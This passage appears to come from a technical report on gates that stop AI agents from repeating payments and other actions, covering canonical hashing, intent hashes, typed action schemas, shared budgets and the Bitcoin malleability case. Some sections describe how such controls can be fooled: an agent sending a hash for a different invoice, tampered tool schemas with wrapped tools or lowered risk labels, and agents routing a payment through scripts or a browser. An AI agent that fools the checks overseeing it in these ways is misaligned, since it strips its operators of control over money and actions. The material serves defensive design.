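{"args": {"invoice": "17", "amount": "500", "memo": null,
          "currency": "USD", "payee": "supplier-a",
          "reference": "pay-002"},
 "tool": "send_payment"}
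```

After JCS, both calls have the same spacing and field order. (The line breaks below are only for the page.)

```
{"args":{"amount":"500.00","currency":"USD","invoice":"17",
"payee":"supplier-a","reference":"pay-001"},"tool":"send_payment"}

{"args":{"amount":"500","currency":"USD","invoice":"17","memo":null,
"payee":"supplier-a","reference":"pay-002"},"tool":"send_payment"}
```

They still differ in the amount, the memo and the reference, so their hashes are unrelated. The gate needs three rules for this tool: write dollar amounts with two decimal places, drop an empty memo, and leave the reference out of the key. Both calls then become:

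```
{"args":{"amount":"500.00","currency":"USD","invoice":"17",
"payee":"supplier-a"},"tool":"send_payment"}
```

The gate computes the SHA-256 hash of this text, finds the matching entry from 10:02 and treats the second request as a repeat. A payment for invoice 18 differs by one character and has an unrelated hash, so the gate treats it as new. Account aliases and currency units need further rules, which depend on a fuller description of the tool.

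The canonical text must also show where each field ends. JSON does this with quotation marks. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft about recording a person's approval of an action, uses a shorter format that joins fields with `&` and `=`. It puts a backslash before each of these characters inside a name or value. Without the backslashes, a single field `a` with the value `b&c=d` would produce the same text as two fields, `a` with the value `b` and `c` with the value `d`.

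Systems that compare hashes must use the same format. Schrock (2026), in *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)*, another individual draft, points out that hashes aren't directly comparable when formats select or encode the important fields differently. A gate that stores JCS hashes can't look up a payment by its OASNT hash. In a later revision, Schrock adds that the system carrying out an action should compute the action's identifier from the operation it is about to perform, or check every important field against a reliable source. If the gate accepted an agent's hash without checking it, the agent could send the hash for invoice 18 with a payment for invoice 17.

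### Three meanings of "intent hash"

Descriptions of agent gates often mention an "intent hash", which can mean a hash of the user's words, an approved plan or the canonical call. Only a hash of the canonical call is a reasonable starting point for detecting repeats.

A hash of the user's words changes with every paraphrase. "Pay supplier A for invoice 17" and "Please settle supplier A's invoice 17" are requests for the same payment but have unrelated hashes. Normalizing case and spacing would not help, because the words differ. The same words can also refer to different payments, as the `pay_latest_invoice` call did on different days. The hash can still be used as evidence of what the user wrote.

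A hash of an approved plan is more stable, because the plan is a structured object, while the conversation around it can vary. Wu and colleagues treat such an "intent object" as trusted input to the gate. The plan may leave choices open, such as which of several suppliers to pay, but the agent must settle them all before the gate decides on the call. The gate can then check that the call stays within the plan. Wu and colleagues note that a match doesn't show that the plan captured the person's request correctly.

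If a plan is to pay all of supplier A's open invoices, the payments for invoices 17 and 18 share a plan hash, so a single-use rule based on that hash would block the second payment. The rule would also let a repeated payment through if the agent loses the bank's reply for invoice 17, someone approves a revised plan, and the agent pays the invoice again under the new plan hash.

A hash of the canonical call covers one concrete operation. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) uses "intent hash" in roughly this sense, for the hash of a structured transaction request. It recommends putting the request in canonical form before hashing it, so that different programs compute the same hash for the same intent. Sorting the fields is enough only if the programs also fill in the values the same way.

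None of these hashes can be used to detect a near match. In Thallapelly's draft, a payment of 100.00 to account `acct_9` has the canonical text `payment.transfer|amount=100.00&payee=acct_9`. Its SHA-256 hash, in the draft's notation, begins with `YlHp3M4J`. In a test case where only the amount differs, the hash begins with `dsMPtqVB`. A gate that must detect similar payments has to store and compare the fields themselves.

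### What different designs put into the hash

Designers choose what to hash for different purposes, many of them unrelated to repeats. *Action Reference* (Etcheverry and Ives, 2026) defines an identifier called action_ref that lets auditors match records from separate systems. The draft was last updated in August 2026 and has no formal standing in the IETF. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that uses hashes both to tie decisions to actions and to stop duplicates. OASNT uses hashes to show what a person approved.

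The table compares how the three designs treat a repeated payment for invoice 17 and a second $500 deposit that the company owes. In both cases, the two calls have identical arguments.

| Design | What enters the hash | Repeated payment for invoice 17 | Second deposit, owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| action_ref | Agent, action type, scope and time | New hash | New hash |
| Faramesh | The canonical action, including its parameters | Same hash; the gate refuses it | Same hash; the gate refuses it unless a policy allows repeats |
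| OASNT action digest | Action type and all parameters | Same hash; a new approval lets it through | Same hash; a new approval lets it through |

#### action_ref

To compute action_ref, a program writes four fields in JCS form and takes the SHA-256 hash of the result. The fields are the acting agent's identifier, the action's type, the action's scope, and the time to the millisecond. General internet rules for dates allow several spellings of the same instant, so Etcheverry and Ives permit only one, such as `2026-10-05T10:02:00.000Z`.

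action_ref includes a timestamp, so it identifies one occurrence. The requests at 10:02 and 10:05 have unrelated identifiers, even if every argument is the same. An auditor can use action_ref to match the gate's decision at 10:02 to the receipt for that attempt, but it doesn't help a gate check whether someone has already paid invoice 17.

Etcheverry and Ives state that action_ref alone doesn't prevent replay. They add a signature and a second identifier, authorization_ref, for the decision that allowed the action. These let a verifier detect a record that someone has attached to a different decision. But authorization_ref is a hash of action_ref, the approved scope, the policy and the time of the decision. If the agent asks again at 10:05 and the gate approves again, both identifiers are new and all the records are consistent. The extra checks can therefore detect a misused record but not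 a second payment that has its own correct records.

An action_ref can identify a retry if ordinary software saves the original timestamp and reuses it. It then works much like an idempotency key.

The hash can also be the same for two different calls, because it leaves out their arguments. If the agent sends the payments for invoices 17 and 18 in the same millisecond, with "supplier-a" as the scope of both, both have the same action_ref. A gate would need the draft's separate hashes of the arguments to tell the two payments apart.

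#### Faramesh

Faramesh (Fatmi, January 2026) hashes the content of an action but not the time of the request. Its canonical form lists the person or organisation the agent acts for, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, the scale of the possible impact and relevant context. The gate computes a hash h from these fields and marks it Consumed(h) once a single-use action has run. It releases an action only if policy permits it and h is not marked as consumed.

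This catches the second request for invoice 17 at 10:05, and would also catch it a month later. Like any key computed only from the content, it also blocks the second deposit. Fatmi lets a policy define actions that may run more than once, and the company would need that exception for deposits. But if the exception covers all $500 deposits to supplier A, the gate no longer catches an accidental repeat. Including a purchase order number or the confirmation's identifier in the content would make the exception unnecessary.

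#### OASNT

An OASNT token is a short-lived record, signed by a person's device, that she approved one action. It contains separate hashes of the action and of the text on her screen, and can contain a third hash of the exact web request.

The screen text lists the action's type and parameters in readable form. It needs its own hash because the device or an application could show the manager one payment and compute the action hash from another. In one of Thallapelly's test cases, the action hash matches the payment the system is about to make, but the text hash belongs to a different payment. The verifier recomputes both hashes and refuses the token. The draft calls this comparison of the screen text "intent binding", yet another meaning of the term. Thallapelly acknowledges that a matching hash shows which text the device signed, but not that the manager read or understood it.

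The hash of the web request covers the raw bytes of the message body, so it changes if the agent's software reorders the fields in the body, while the action hash stays the same. One token can therefore tie an approval to an action at two of the levels described earlier, bytes and canonical call.

OASNT detects replay by checking a nonce in the token. The verifier stores the nonce only after every other check has passed, because otherwise someone could submit a damaged copy of a token and use up the nonce before the genuine token arrived. The verifier doesn't check whether an earlier token had the same action hash, so a fresh token for the same payment passes. A gate could also store action hashes to find repeats, but the hashed action would need to include the invoice number, because the payment in Thallapelly's example has only an amount and a payee.

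#### CAVA

*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) proposes hashing "selected" fields of a standard action record. This is meant to give an action the same hash whether the agent uses a command line, a browser or a tool call. Wang's company sells software built on the design. The record has fields for the tool, the operation, the systems involved and the target, such as an account, but none specifically for an amount or an invoice number. Unless a designer adds the invoice number to the target or to the record's metadata, the payments for invoices 17 and 18 could get the same hash.

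The record also includes the route the agent used. If a designer includes that field in the hash, a payment through the browser won't match the same payment through a tool call, even though the hash is meant to match them. Wang reports that CAVA kept the same identity across rewritten actions in a benchmark of 384 variants, while methods that compared raw text failed. The variants come from 96 scenarios in the paper's own test set, so the result provides little evidence about fields that those scenarios don't vary.

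### What a million duplicates can test

Fatmi tested Faramesh's protection against duplicates by sending 1,000,000 copies of a request through 64 concurrent workers. None of the copies caused a second execution, and every worker received the same decision. Each hash starts with no entry, moves to "pending" and ends with a final decision. The change to the final state uses compare-and-swap, an operation that updates a value only if it hasn't changed in the meantime. Other workers wait and receive the stored decision. In a smaller test, 500 requests waited for one human approval, and half received it within 2.1 milliseconds of its arrival.

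This is good evidence that the lookup is atomic, so two workers can't both find the entry free. The gate ran as a single process on one computer, so the test doesn't show how several gates would coordinate or what would happen if one restored an old backup.

It also provides almost no evidence about canonicalisation, because all one million requests had the same hash by design. Even a perfect lookup misses a repeat if the gate computes a different hash for it. Another of Fatmi's tests produced the same hash in all 10,000 trials, which shows consistency, but a faulty converter that gave every action the same hash would pass both tests.

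Another test does check whether the gate distinguishes different actions. Fatmi tried 10,000 times to use an old permission for a new action, and the gate refused every attempt. A converter that gave every action the same hash would have failed this test. But the paper doesn't report how similar the old and new actions were, so we can't tell whether the gate would distinguish invoice 17 from invoice 18. A proper test needs many pairs of calls that people have labelled in advance as the same or different, including pairs that differ in a single important field.

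An example in Fatmi's paper shows why the labels matter. Three versions of an email go to the same address with the subject "hi". The first two have the body "ok" and differ only in field order. The third has a space after "ok" and an extra field called `meta` that contains only an empty value. Faramesh converts all three to the same text and gives them one hash. JCS would match the first two but not the third, because JCS changes neither the text inside a field nor the list of fields.

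Dropping the space seems right for a rule against repeats, because if the agent has already sent "ok", a second email containing "ok" with a space after it is almost certainly a repeat. The case for dropping it is weaker for an approval, because the person approved one text and the recipient may get another. The difference is trivial here, but the same conversion applied to a tool that sets passwords would treat two different passwords as one. With two separate keys, a designer could trim the text when checking for repeats and preserve it when checking approvals, but Faramesh uses a single hash for both.

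### When Bitcoin's transaction identifiers changed

Bitcoin had a version of this problem. The network identified each transaction by a hash of all its data, including the signature. A signature can't cover itself, so other people could rewrite the signature in another valid encoding without the owner's key. This changed the hash but not the payer, recipient or amount. Princeton CITP's *Understanding Bitcoin's transaction malleability problem* (2014) explains that this was possible because the identifier covered more of the transaction than the signature did.

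The network accepted only one version of each transaction, so the change did not by itself move any money twice. But if the altered version went through, a payer who watched only for the original identifier would conclude that the payment had failed and pay again. Bitcoin's main software avoided this error because it tracked which sums remained unspent, based on every confirmed transaction.

MtGox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, stopped withdrawals on 7 February 2014 and three days later blamed transaction malleability. It filed for bankruptcy at the end of the month, reporting a loss of more than 850,000 bitcoins. In *Bitcoin Transaction Malleability and MtGox*, Decker and Wattenhofer (2014) checked the malleability explanation against records they had collected from the network since January 2013.

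To find altered copies, they removed the signature data from each transaction and used the rest as a key, so all versions of one payment fell into the same group. The key was in effect a canonical form that left out the part people could change. They found 35,202 groups with conflicting versions, involving 302,700 bitcoins in total. In about a fifth of the cases where they could identify an altered copy of a confirmed payment, the network had confirmed the copy instead of the original.

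The timing of the attempts weakens MtGox's explanation. Only 421 of the groups, worth about 1,811 bitcoins, dated from before the exchange stopped withdrawals. Since most attempts failed, Decker and Wattenhofer estimated that people could have used malleability to steal at most about 386 bitcoins, from MtGox or anyone else. More than 25,000 attempts came in the two days after MtGox publicly blamed malleability, apparently from imitators. Decker and Wattenhofer's records can't rule out thefts before 2013, but they make it very unlikely that malleability explains most of the loss.

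*BIP 141* (Lombrozo, Lau and Wuille, 2015) later took signatures out of the hash by moving them into a separate structure, a change the Bitcoin network adopted in August 2017. It explains that a transaction's effects depend entirely on which sums it spends and which new ones it creates, while signatures serve only to check that it is valid. A designer can apply the same test to the agent's `reference` field, which the payment service may need for processing but which doesn't affect who gets paid or for what.

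Even with the signatures removed, Decker and Wattenhofer couldn't tell whether two separate payments of the same value to the same address were both intended, or whether an automated system had wrongly marked the first one as failed and sent another.

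## Changed parameters: typed action schemas

Decker and Wattenhofer couldn't tell intended payments from accidental ones because a Bitcoin transaction doesn't record its purpose. A company can require its agents to state the purpose of each action. A typed action schema is a finite list of the actions an agent may request, with a fixed set of fields for each action and a type for each field. To support single-use and supersession rules, it must also specify which fields belong in the single-use key, which in the slot key, and which in neither.

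### A schema for invoice payments

Suppose the company replaces `send_payment` with an action called `pay_invoice`:

| Field | Type and check | Single-use key | Slot key |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issuer` | A supplier's identifier in the company's register | Yes | Yes |
| `invoice` | The identifier of an invoice the register lists for that supplier | Yes | Yes |
| `instalment` | A whole number from the approved payment plan, normally 1 | Yes | No |
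| `amount_cents` | A whole number above zero | No | No |
| `currency` | A code from a fixed list | No | No |
| `account` | The identifier of a bank account the company has verified | No | No |
| `pay_on` | A date | No | No |
| `reference` | Short free text | No | No |

The payment of invoice 17 has the single-use key (`supplier-a`, `inv-17`, 1) and the slot key (`supplier-a`, `inv-17`). The keys differ because instalments of one invoice share a slot but need separate single-use records.

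The amount, account and date are in neither key, but the gate still compares them with what the manager approved. A transaction-token draft submitted to the IETF identifies an action by its tool, a digest of all its parameters and its target resource. That works well for approvals, but as a repeat key it would miss repeats whenever the agent made up a new `reference`.

Storing money as a whole number of cents removes the difference between `500`, `500.00` and `5e2`, but it makes a new mistake possible. An agent that sends `500`, meaning dollars, would pay supplier A $5.00. The gate can catch this by comparing the amount with the register, which shows $500 outstanding on invoice 17.

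The agent may know the account only as "supplier A's usual account". *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) proposes that tools accept such descriptions and look up the identifiers themselves. If "downtown branch" fits two stores, the tool returns both for the agent to choose from. But the tool chooses automatically when one candidate's relevance score is high enough, which seems too risky for bank accounts. In the paper's own validation, tools with a confidence score above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time. A payment gate should require exactly one match, and should find it before the manager approves the payment, so that she sees the real account.

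Pan and Hou's tool definitions have one list of key fields, for detecting duplicates. A company that also wants supersession rules would have to add a second list for the slot key. Li also recommends that tools declare more about the sink: a standard argument for the idempotency key, a way to look up the result of every write, and the longest time a request can stay in transit. With those facts in the schema, the gate could recover from a lost reply without a separate rule for each service.

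### Why the invoice number needs a register

The schema depends heavily on the `invoice` field. The table compares three designs in a case where the company has already paid invoice 17. The first builds its key from the payee and whatever text the agent types as the invoice number. The second has no invoice field and builds its key from the payee and amount. The third uses the register's identifier.

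| Next request | Number as free text | No invoice number | Number from the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 17 again, written `INV-17` | Pays twice | Refuses | Refuses |
| Invoice 17 again, for $499 | Refuses | Pays twice | Refuses |
| Invoice 18, for $500 | Pays | Wrongly refuses | Pays |

Free text can also cause false repeats. If the agent types "October invoice" for both invoices, the first design blocks the second payment.

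With a register, the gate converts `17`, `INV-17` and `invoice no. 17` to the same identifier, or returns an error if it finds no match. This works only if someone other than the agent maintains the register. An agent that can add entries might lose track of invoice 17 and enter it again under a new identifier. People make the same mistake when they scan an invoice twice, so the register should flag a second entry with the same supplier and printed number.

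Some payments have no invoice, such as the deposits for two machines discussed earlier. The company could define a `pay_deposit` action whose key contains a purchase order number. It shouldn't make `invoice` optional in `pay_invoice`, because every payment to supplier A without an invoice number would then have the same key.

### What a fixed list of actions guarantees

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a general version of such a schema, called a Finite Action Calculus. It consists of a finite set of action types, a type system for their parameters, a set of policy rules, and a function σ that returns "allow" or "deny". The paper's example for a research assistant includes `ReadDoc(doc_id)` and `SendEmail(to, subject, body)`.

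The model proposes an action from the list. A checker that contains no language model then computes σ from the action, its parameters and the context. If the result is "allow", a trusted adapter turns the action into a real tool call. Bhattarai and Vu prove that if σ is correct and every call goes through the checker, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is off the list or that σ denies.

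This guarantee doesn't cover repeats. The listed context includes identity, session, security labels and tool capabilities, but no record of past actions. If none of these has changed, σ gives a second payment of invoice 17 the same answer as the first. The calculus also limits only the types of action. `SendEmail` is a single type, but its `body` can hold any text, so a gate still has to decide when two emails count as the same.

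*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) adds the missing history with a Petri net, a model in which "places" hold marks and "transitions" use them up or create them. An interface maps each proposal to a named transition and refuses any proposal that doesn't correspond to one. The harness runs the call only if the transition has the marks it needs, a supervisor program permits it, and a validator accepts the arguments.

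For example, the manager's approval adds one mark to a place called "approved", and paying the invoice removes it. A second attempt to pay finds no mark, however the agent words it. If the place starts with M₀ marks, the number left is

M = M₀ + approvals − payments

and since M can't fall below zero, payments can never outnumber approvals plus M₀. The designer has to state whether a transition spends its mark or only checks that the mark is there. If paying only checks it, one approval allows any number of payments.

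Each new approval adds a mark, so this net limits payments per approval. To enforce the stricter rule of one payment per invoice, the designer can add a place that starts with one mark for invoice 17 and that no approval refills. If a reply is lost, the first attempt has already used the mark, so the net would block a retry even if the bank never paid. The designer therefore has to add a recovery transition that resends the payment with its original idempotency key.

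Marks can carry data, such as a hash of the item the manager approved, which prevents the agent from using invoice 17's approval for invoice 18. Gu and Zhu can compute the supervisor only if each kind of data has finitely many values, so the net represents an email by its class rather than its full text.

Their proofs apply to the running system only if the net describes it faithfully, and they call the interface the part most prone to error. In one of their examples, the interface maps a call that deletes the production database to the transition for deleting a test copy. The net then permits the call, and the company loses its data. If the interface maps a payment of invoice 17 to the transition for invoice 18, the company may pay invoice 17 twice without breaking a rule of the net.

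### Hashing typed fields safely

A gate that hashes only the values of a call may treat different actions as the same if their values match. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans's *EIP 712*, an Ethereum standard for signing typed messages, gives a real example in which two token standards both have a function `transfer(address,uint256)`. The `uint256` is an amount in one standard and identifies a particular item in the other.

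EIP-712 prevents this confusion by including the type in the hash. A program first hashes a type definition such as `Mail(address from,address to,string contents)`, then hashes the result together with the message's values. The signature also covers a "domain separator", which can contain the application's name, its version and the contract that will check the signature. Two applications with identical message types therefore can't accept each other's signatures.

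Bloemen and colleagues require the encoding to be deterministic, so a message always has the same encoding, and injective, so two different messages never share one. Both properties suit approvals. To detect repeats, the company could define a second type with only the key fields, such as `PaymentKey(string issuer,string invoice,uint256 instalment)`, and look up its hash.

The standard leaves replay protection to the application, which must reject a message it has already accepted or make the action idempotent. In an example from Ethernauta's *EIP-712*, a software library's documentation, a message that lets someone spend the owner's money includes the owner, spender, amount, a nonce and a deadline. As with the tokens discussed earlier, the nonce lets the application reject a repeated message but not a new one for the same payment.

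### How well tool-specific rules worked in CapLease

The best available test of such rules is the one by Xu and colleagues described earlier. Adding conversion rules written for individual tools reduced the number of equivalent pairs that CapLease missed from about 45 to 3 out of 324.

The baseline recognised about 279 of the 324 pairs. It probably did a fair amount of general conversion, since comparing raw text would normally miss far more. The tool-specific rules recognised 42 of the 45 remaining pairs, so someone who knew the tools could write rules for most of what the baseline missed.

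The limit of about 1% given earlier for false repeats is based on seeing no errors in 324 pairs. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³²⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.92%. So at 95% confidence, the gate could still wrongly match up to about nine in every 1,000 such pairs. A similar calculation for the 3 misses in 324 gives a range of 0.2% to 2.7% for the true miss rate.

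These ranges assume the pairs are a random sample of what the gate will receive. But Xu and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and a conversion rule can only remove kinds of variation its author thought of. A company should therefore expect a higher miss rate on its own tools at first, and add every miss it finds to its test set.

### When the schema itself is wrong

A schema can mislead the gate if someone has altered it. Xu and colleagues tested this with 74 tool schemas from AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark. Of these, 27 described high-risk tools and 47 described harmless ones. They made six versions of each schema, including one with the real tool inside a general-purpose wrapper and one with a lowered risk label. They then compared five ways of classifying the versions.

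When the gate classified tools by their names or by the text of their schemas, it accepted all 27 wrapped high-risk tools. When it trusted unsigned labels, it accepted all 27 tools whose risk labels had been lowered. When the schema included a signed description of what the tool does, the gate rejected all 54 of these and still accepted all 47 wrapped harmless tools. The company should therefore sign its schemas and prevent the agent from editing them.

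A signature doesn't help if the person who wrote the schema made a mistake. Xu and colleagues introduced one error at a time into descriptions the gate relied on, then counted how many of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

| Error in the trusted description | Unsafe cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| A tool with side effects marked as read-only | 9,302 | 97.1% |
| Outside text treated as coming from the user | 9,020 | 94.1% |
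| The organisation's policy left out | 141 | 1.5% |

These tests concern the permission check that runs before CapLease counts anything, but a wrong label can cause similar errors in a repeat check. If someone marks `pay_invoice` as read-only, nothing requires the gate to keep a single-use record for it. Marking it idempotent is just as bad, because the gate may then resend the payment after a timeout. The Model Context Protocol lets a server label its own tools idempotent, but Li points out that the label is only advisory. A gate shouldn't rely on it for payments unless someone at the company has checked it.

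### Near repeats and split payments

Suppose the agent has paid invoice 17 and later requests a different amount for it, $499, perhaps because it subtracted a bank fee. The schema above doesn't include the amount in the key, so the gate finds the earlier record and refuses the payment.

Near repeats are harder to catch when nothing identifies the debt and the amount has to be part of the key. Rounding amounts into bands fails at the edges. Rounding down to a multiple of $10, for example, separates $499 from $500. If amounts are spread evenly and bands have width w, two amounts that differ by d, where d is less than w, fall into different bands with probability d/w. With $10 bands, the gate misses 10% of repeats that are $1 apart. Widening the bands to $100 cuts this to 1%, but then a payment of $400 matches one of $499.

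Checking the neighbouring bands as well would catch every pair less than one band apart. But this is another "close enough" test, so what the gate releases would depend on the order of the requests, as explained earlier.

The same formula applies to the coarse timestamp in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. If each timestamp period lasts an hour and the agent retries after three minutes, about 5% of retries get a new key.

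A tolerance band works better when the gate compares each amount with one fixed figure. If supplier A's invoice is for $500, the gate can send a person any payment that differs from that by more than $5. Because the gate compares every request with the same $500, a series of small differences can't add up to a large one.

A payment may also be split, either because the company agreed to pay invoice 17 in two payments of $250 or because an agent decided to do so by itself. No identity test on single payments can show whether the company has overpaid, because that depends on the sum of the payments. The gate can instead keep a running total for each invoice. If the company owes $500 and the total so far is P, the gate releases a payment of x only if P + x ≤ $500.

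This rule allows two payments of $250 and refuses a third. It refuses $499 after a payment of $500, and allows only $1 more after a payment of $499. The order of requests can still determine which ones the gate allows, but the total never exceeds the debt. The gate has to count a payment with an unknown outcome toward the total until someone confirms that it failed. When the bank returns a payment, the gate subtracts it from the total.

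The gate still needs the single-use key alongside the total. As with the October and November deposits discussed earlier, paying October's $250 twice stays within the total but uses up November's money. With the `instalment` field in the key, the second request matches October's payment, so the gate handles it as a retry.

A budget also has to be narrow enough to prevent duplicate payments. A ceiling of $5,000 a month for supplier A would let the agent pay invoice 17 twice if the month's other payments left room. A company could reasonably set a total for each invoice to prevent overpayment, and also a monthly ceiling to limit the loss if the keys failed.

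### Budgets that several agents share

A monthly ceiling usually covers many payments by different agents. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, separates this kind of permission from the approval of one exact action. For example, an operator might let an agent buy a class of supplies up to a total sum and until a set date, without asking a person to approve each purchase. The draft requires both a signed statement of the limits and a shared, durable record of what agents have reserved and spent. The statement alone can't enforce the limit, because two agents holding copies of it would have no record of each other's purchases.

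MasuGate, the system by Peng and Wu, keeps such a record for rules that depend on changing totals. Each tool comes with a contract that lists the shared facts it reads or changes, called scopes. A budget rule that reads the research team's spending and a transfer that adds to it both have the scope `team-budget:research`. MasuGate runs operations that share a scope one at a time, from the check until the effect, and lets others run at the same time. In their example of two agents competing for a team's last credit, the second check would run after the first transfer, and MasuGate would refuse the second transfer.

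Peng and Wu tested this with 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget with room for 50. Cedar, a policy engine that received the team's spending as part of each request, allowed about 81 on average. MasuGate and a single lock on the whole system both allowed exactly 50 in every run. In a test where each operation took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 1.64 times as many transfers per second as the lock because most transfers used different budgets.

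Approvals complicate shared budgets, because the money may be gone by the time a manager answers. MasuGate can check the total again after she approves, or reserve the money while she decides. In a test where other transfers drew on the same budget during a one-second wait, checking again kept every total within its limit but made all the waiting approvals useless, whereas reserving the money left them all usable. For supplier payments, reserving seems better, since a manager who has approved a payment will expect it to go out. However, other payments may have to be refused while she decides.

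A budget limits only the total it tracks. In a simulated purchasing workflow, Peng and Wu also tested Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has a built-in limit on each agent's daily costs. That limit held in every run. But the toolkit checked team budgets and stock before a delay and didn't recheck them afterward, so one team and one stock item exceeded their limits every time. On average, 12.6 of the toolkit's 71.6 completed workflows relied on an outdated check, while none of MasuGate's 70.6 did.

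All these tests used scripted requests without a language model, so they show how the systems handle simultaneous requests but not how often agents send them. The guarantee also requires complete contracts. If the contract for a payment tool omits the team's budget, MasuGate won't protect that budget, whereas naming an extra scope only makes some operations wait. Peng and Wu leave a protocol for outside services to future work, so a company that pays through a bank still needs idempotency keys and a way to resolve unknown outcomes.

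### Upgrading a schema without forgetting the past

Changing a schema can let a single-use action run twice. Suppose version 1 of `pay_invoice` had no `instalment` field and built its single-use key from the supplier and invoice number. The company paid invoice 17 under version 1. After the upgrade, an agent requests the payment again, and the gate computes a key from three fields instead of two. The new hash doesn't match the old one, so the lookup finds nothing and the company pays twice.

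The same happens if the key includes the schema's version number, even when no key field has changed. In EIP-712, signatures from different versions of an application are incompatible by design, and renaming a field changes the type's hash. Bloemen and colleagues argue that incompatibility is preferable in a hashing standard. But they rejected a proposal to include documentation in the hash, because every correction to the documentation would have invalidated old signatures.

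Treating a changed tool as incompatible with its earlier version is a cautious choice for permissions. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, does this by putting a hash of the agent's full tool list in its certificate, so that any change to a tool invalidates the certificate. Someone should review a changed tool before the agent uses it again. After an upgrade, the gate should be ready to discard old approvals, but it must keep its record of old actions, because the upgrade doesn't undo past payments.

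To do this, the company can give the key definition its own version number, which changes only when the key fields or their conversion rules change. The gate also has to store each action's fields along with the hash, because it needs them to compute the new key for an old payment and can't recover them from the hash.

When the definition changes, the gate can compute new keys for all its records before it accepts requests under the new schema, or it can look up each request under both definitions until the old records no longer matter. If several copies of the gate are running, the company must not run old copies alongside new ones, because an old copy can't find a payment that a new copy recorded only under the new key.

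Old records may lack information that the new key requires. The version 1 record for invoice 17 has no instalment number. If the gate assumes it was instalment 1, it will treat a request for instalment 2 as new, although the company may already have paid the full $500. It is safer for the gate to block every instalment of invoice 17 until someone has checked the old record. If the company instead removes the `instalment` field, the records for two instalments get the same key, and the gate has to keep the more restrictive status. A merged entry should count as unresolved if either payment has an unknown outcome.

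In CapLease, the sink's idempotency key depends partly on the tool. If an upgrade renames `send_payment` to `pay_invoice` and the gate recomputes the key when retrying a payment whose reply was lost, the bank receives a new key and may pay again. The gate should save the original key and use it for every retry.

### Shell commands and other free-form tools

Writing schemas takes work because each tool needs its own fields and key, and Pan and Hou's production system has 85 tools. The work is manageable for a company whose agents mostly pay invoices and update records, since it can start with the few tools that move money or send messages.

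A tool that runs shell commands doesn't fit this approach. The company could define an action `run_command` with one text field, but the gate could then compare only the text. Two commands with no words in common can have the same effect. As with `pay_latest_invoice`, the same command can also have different effects on different days.

Bhattarai and Vu deliberately exclude free-form execution. They argue that every useful deployment restricts its agents somehow, and that a company can add any legitimate use to the list of allowed actions. This is convincing for payments, where the company knows in advance what its agents should do, but much less so for an agent that writes software, which is useful largely because it can combine commands in ways that nobody listed. Their position paper suggests that a usable system should wrongly block less than 5% of ordinary actions and reduce task success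 by less than 10%, but it measures neither.

A company can often keep the shell and still enforce single-use rules if commands can't reach the sink. The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, a closed environment without the bank's credentials, and must request `pay_invoice` to move money. Gu and Zhu recommend that only a trusted broker hold the credentials tools need. Repeating a command in the sandbox may waste time or damage a file, but it can't pay supplier A twice.

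This solution doesn't work where the free-form command is itself the effect, as when an agent changes a live database or runs a deployment script. The company can turn the most common operations into typed actions and send the rest to a person. It can also derive a key from the exact text, but this catches little beyond identical copies. A list of fields for one tool also doesn't show how to recognise the same effect when it is produced through different tools.

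After every refusal, the agent also has to find another way to finish its work. In 100 tasks that Xu and colleagues used to test recovery, agents completed 9 safely at first, 37 when the gate returned structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason for the refusal to plan again. A typed schema makes such feedback easy to produce because the gate can identify the field that failed, for example "invoice 17 has no balance outstanding". A gate that receives only the text of a shell command often can't give a reason for refusing it.

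## Different tools, same effect: checking semantic equivalence

A typed schema covers only the actions that go through it. Suppose the agent pays invoice 17 with `pay_invoice`, doesn't receive the reply and tries another route. It might write a script that contacts the bank directly, or fill in the bank's online payment form through an automated browser. All three routes move $500 from the company to supplier A, but the gate would have to compare a typed call with a script or a series of browser actions.

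| Route | What the gate can read | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Call to `pay_invoice` | Supplier, invoice and amount in separate fields | Nothing that the key needs |
| Script | The text of the program | The amount, if the program computes it while running |
| Browser | Clicks, keystrokes and the current page | The payee and amount, if the agent entered them on an earlier page |

A company can close the extra routes, as with the sandbox described earlier, and for payments it usually should. If it leaves them open, the gate has to check whether two requests that look nothing alike would have the same effect.

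### When one call has different effects

As with `pay_latest_invoice`, the same call can have different effects in different states. Suppose the company keeps a prepaid balance with supplier A, and the agent has one tool that adds $500 to the balance and another that sets it to $500.

| Balance before the call | After "add $500" | After "set to $500" |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 | $500 |
| $200 | $700 | $500 |
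| $500 | $1,000 | $500 |

Anyone who tried both tools on an empty account would conclude that they do the same thing. Zhu and Wang therefore count two actions as equivalent only if they lead to the same result from every permitted starting state. In symbols, actions e₁ and e₂ are equivalent when

Ω(e₁(S)) = Ω(e₂(S)) for every S

Here S is a starting state, e₁(S) is the state after the first action, and Ω picks out the facts that count. The designer has to choose Ω. The script and the browser can be equivalent if Ω covers only who was paid, how much and for what, but never if it also covers the bank's log of how each payment arrived.

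For a single-use rule, the narrower question is whether the new request would redo something already on record, and the answer can depend on the order of the calls. If the agent sets an empty balance to $500 and then adds $500, the company has put in $1,000. If it adds first and then sets, the second call does nothing and the balance stays at $500. So the second call repeats the first only when "add" follows "set". Equal keys can't express this, since equality works in both directions. The cautious choice is to give both calls the same key, which blocks the harmless call along with the harmful one.

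Setting the balance is idempotent, but a late repeat can still cause an unwanted payment. If the company spends $300 of the $500 balance and the agent then resends the old "set to $500", the company pays in another $300.

### Why no checker can handle every program

A script can contain any program, and no checker can compare all programs correctly. To see why, suppose one could. Take any program P that has no outside effects and write two scripts, one that pays invoice 17 and one that runs P and then pays invoice 17. The scripts have the same effect exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

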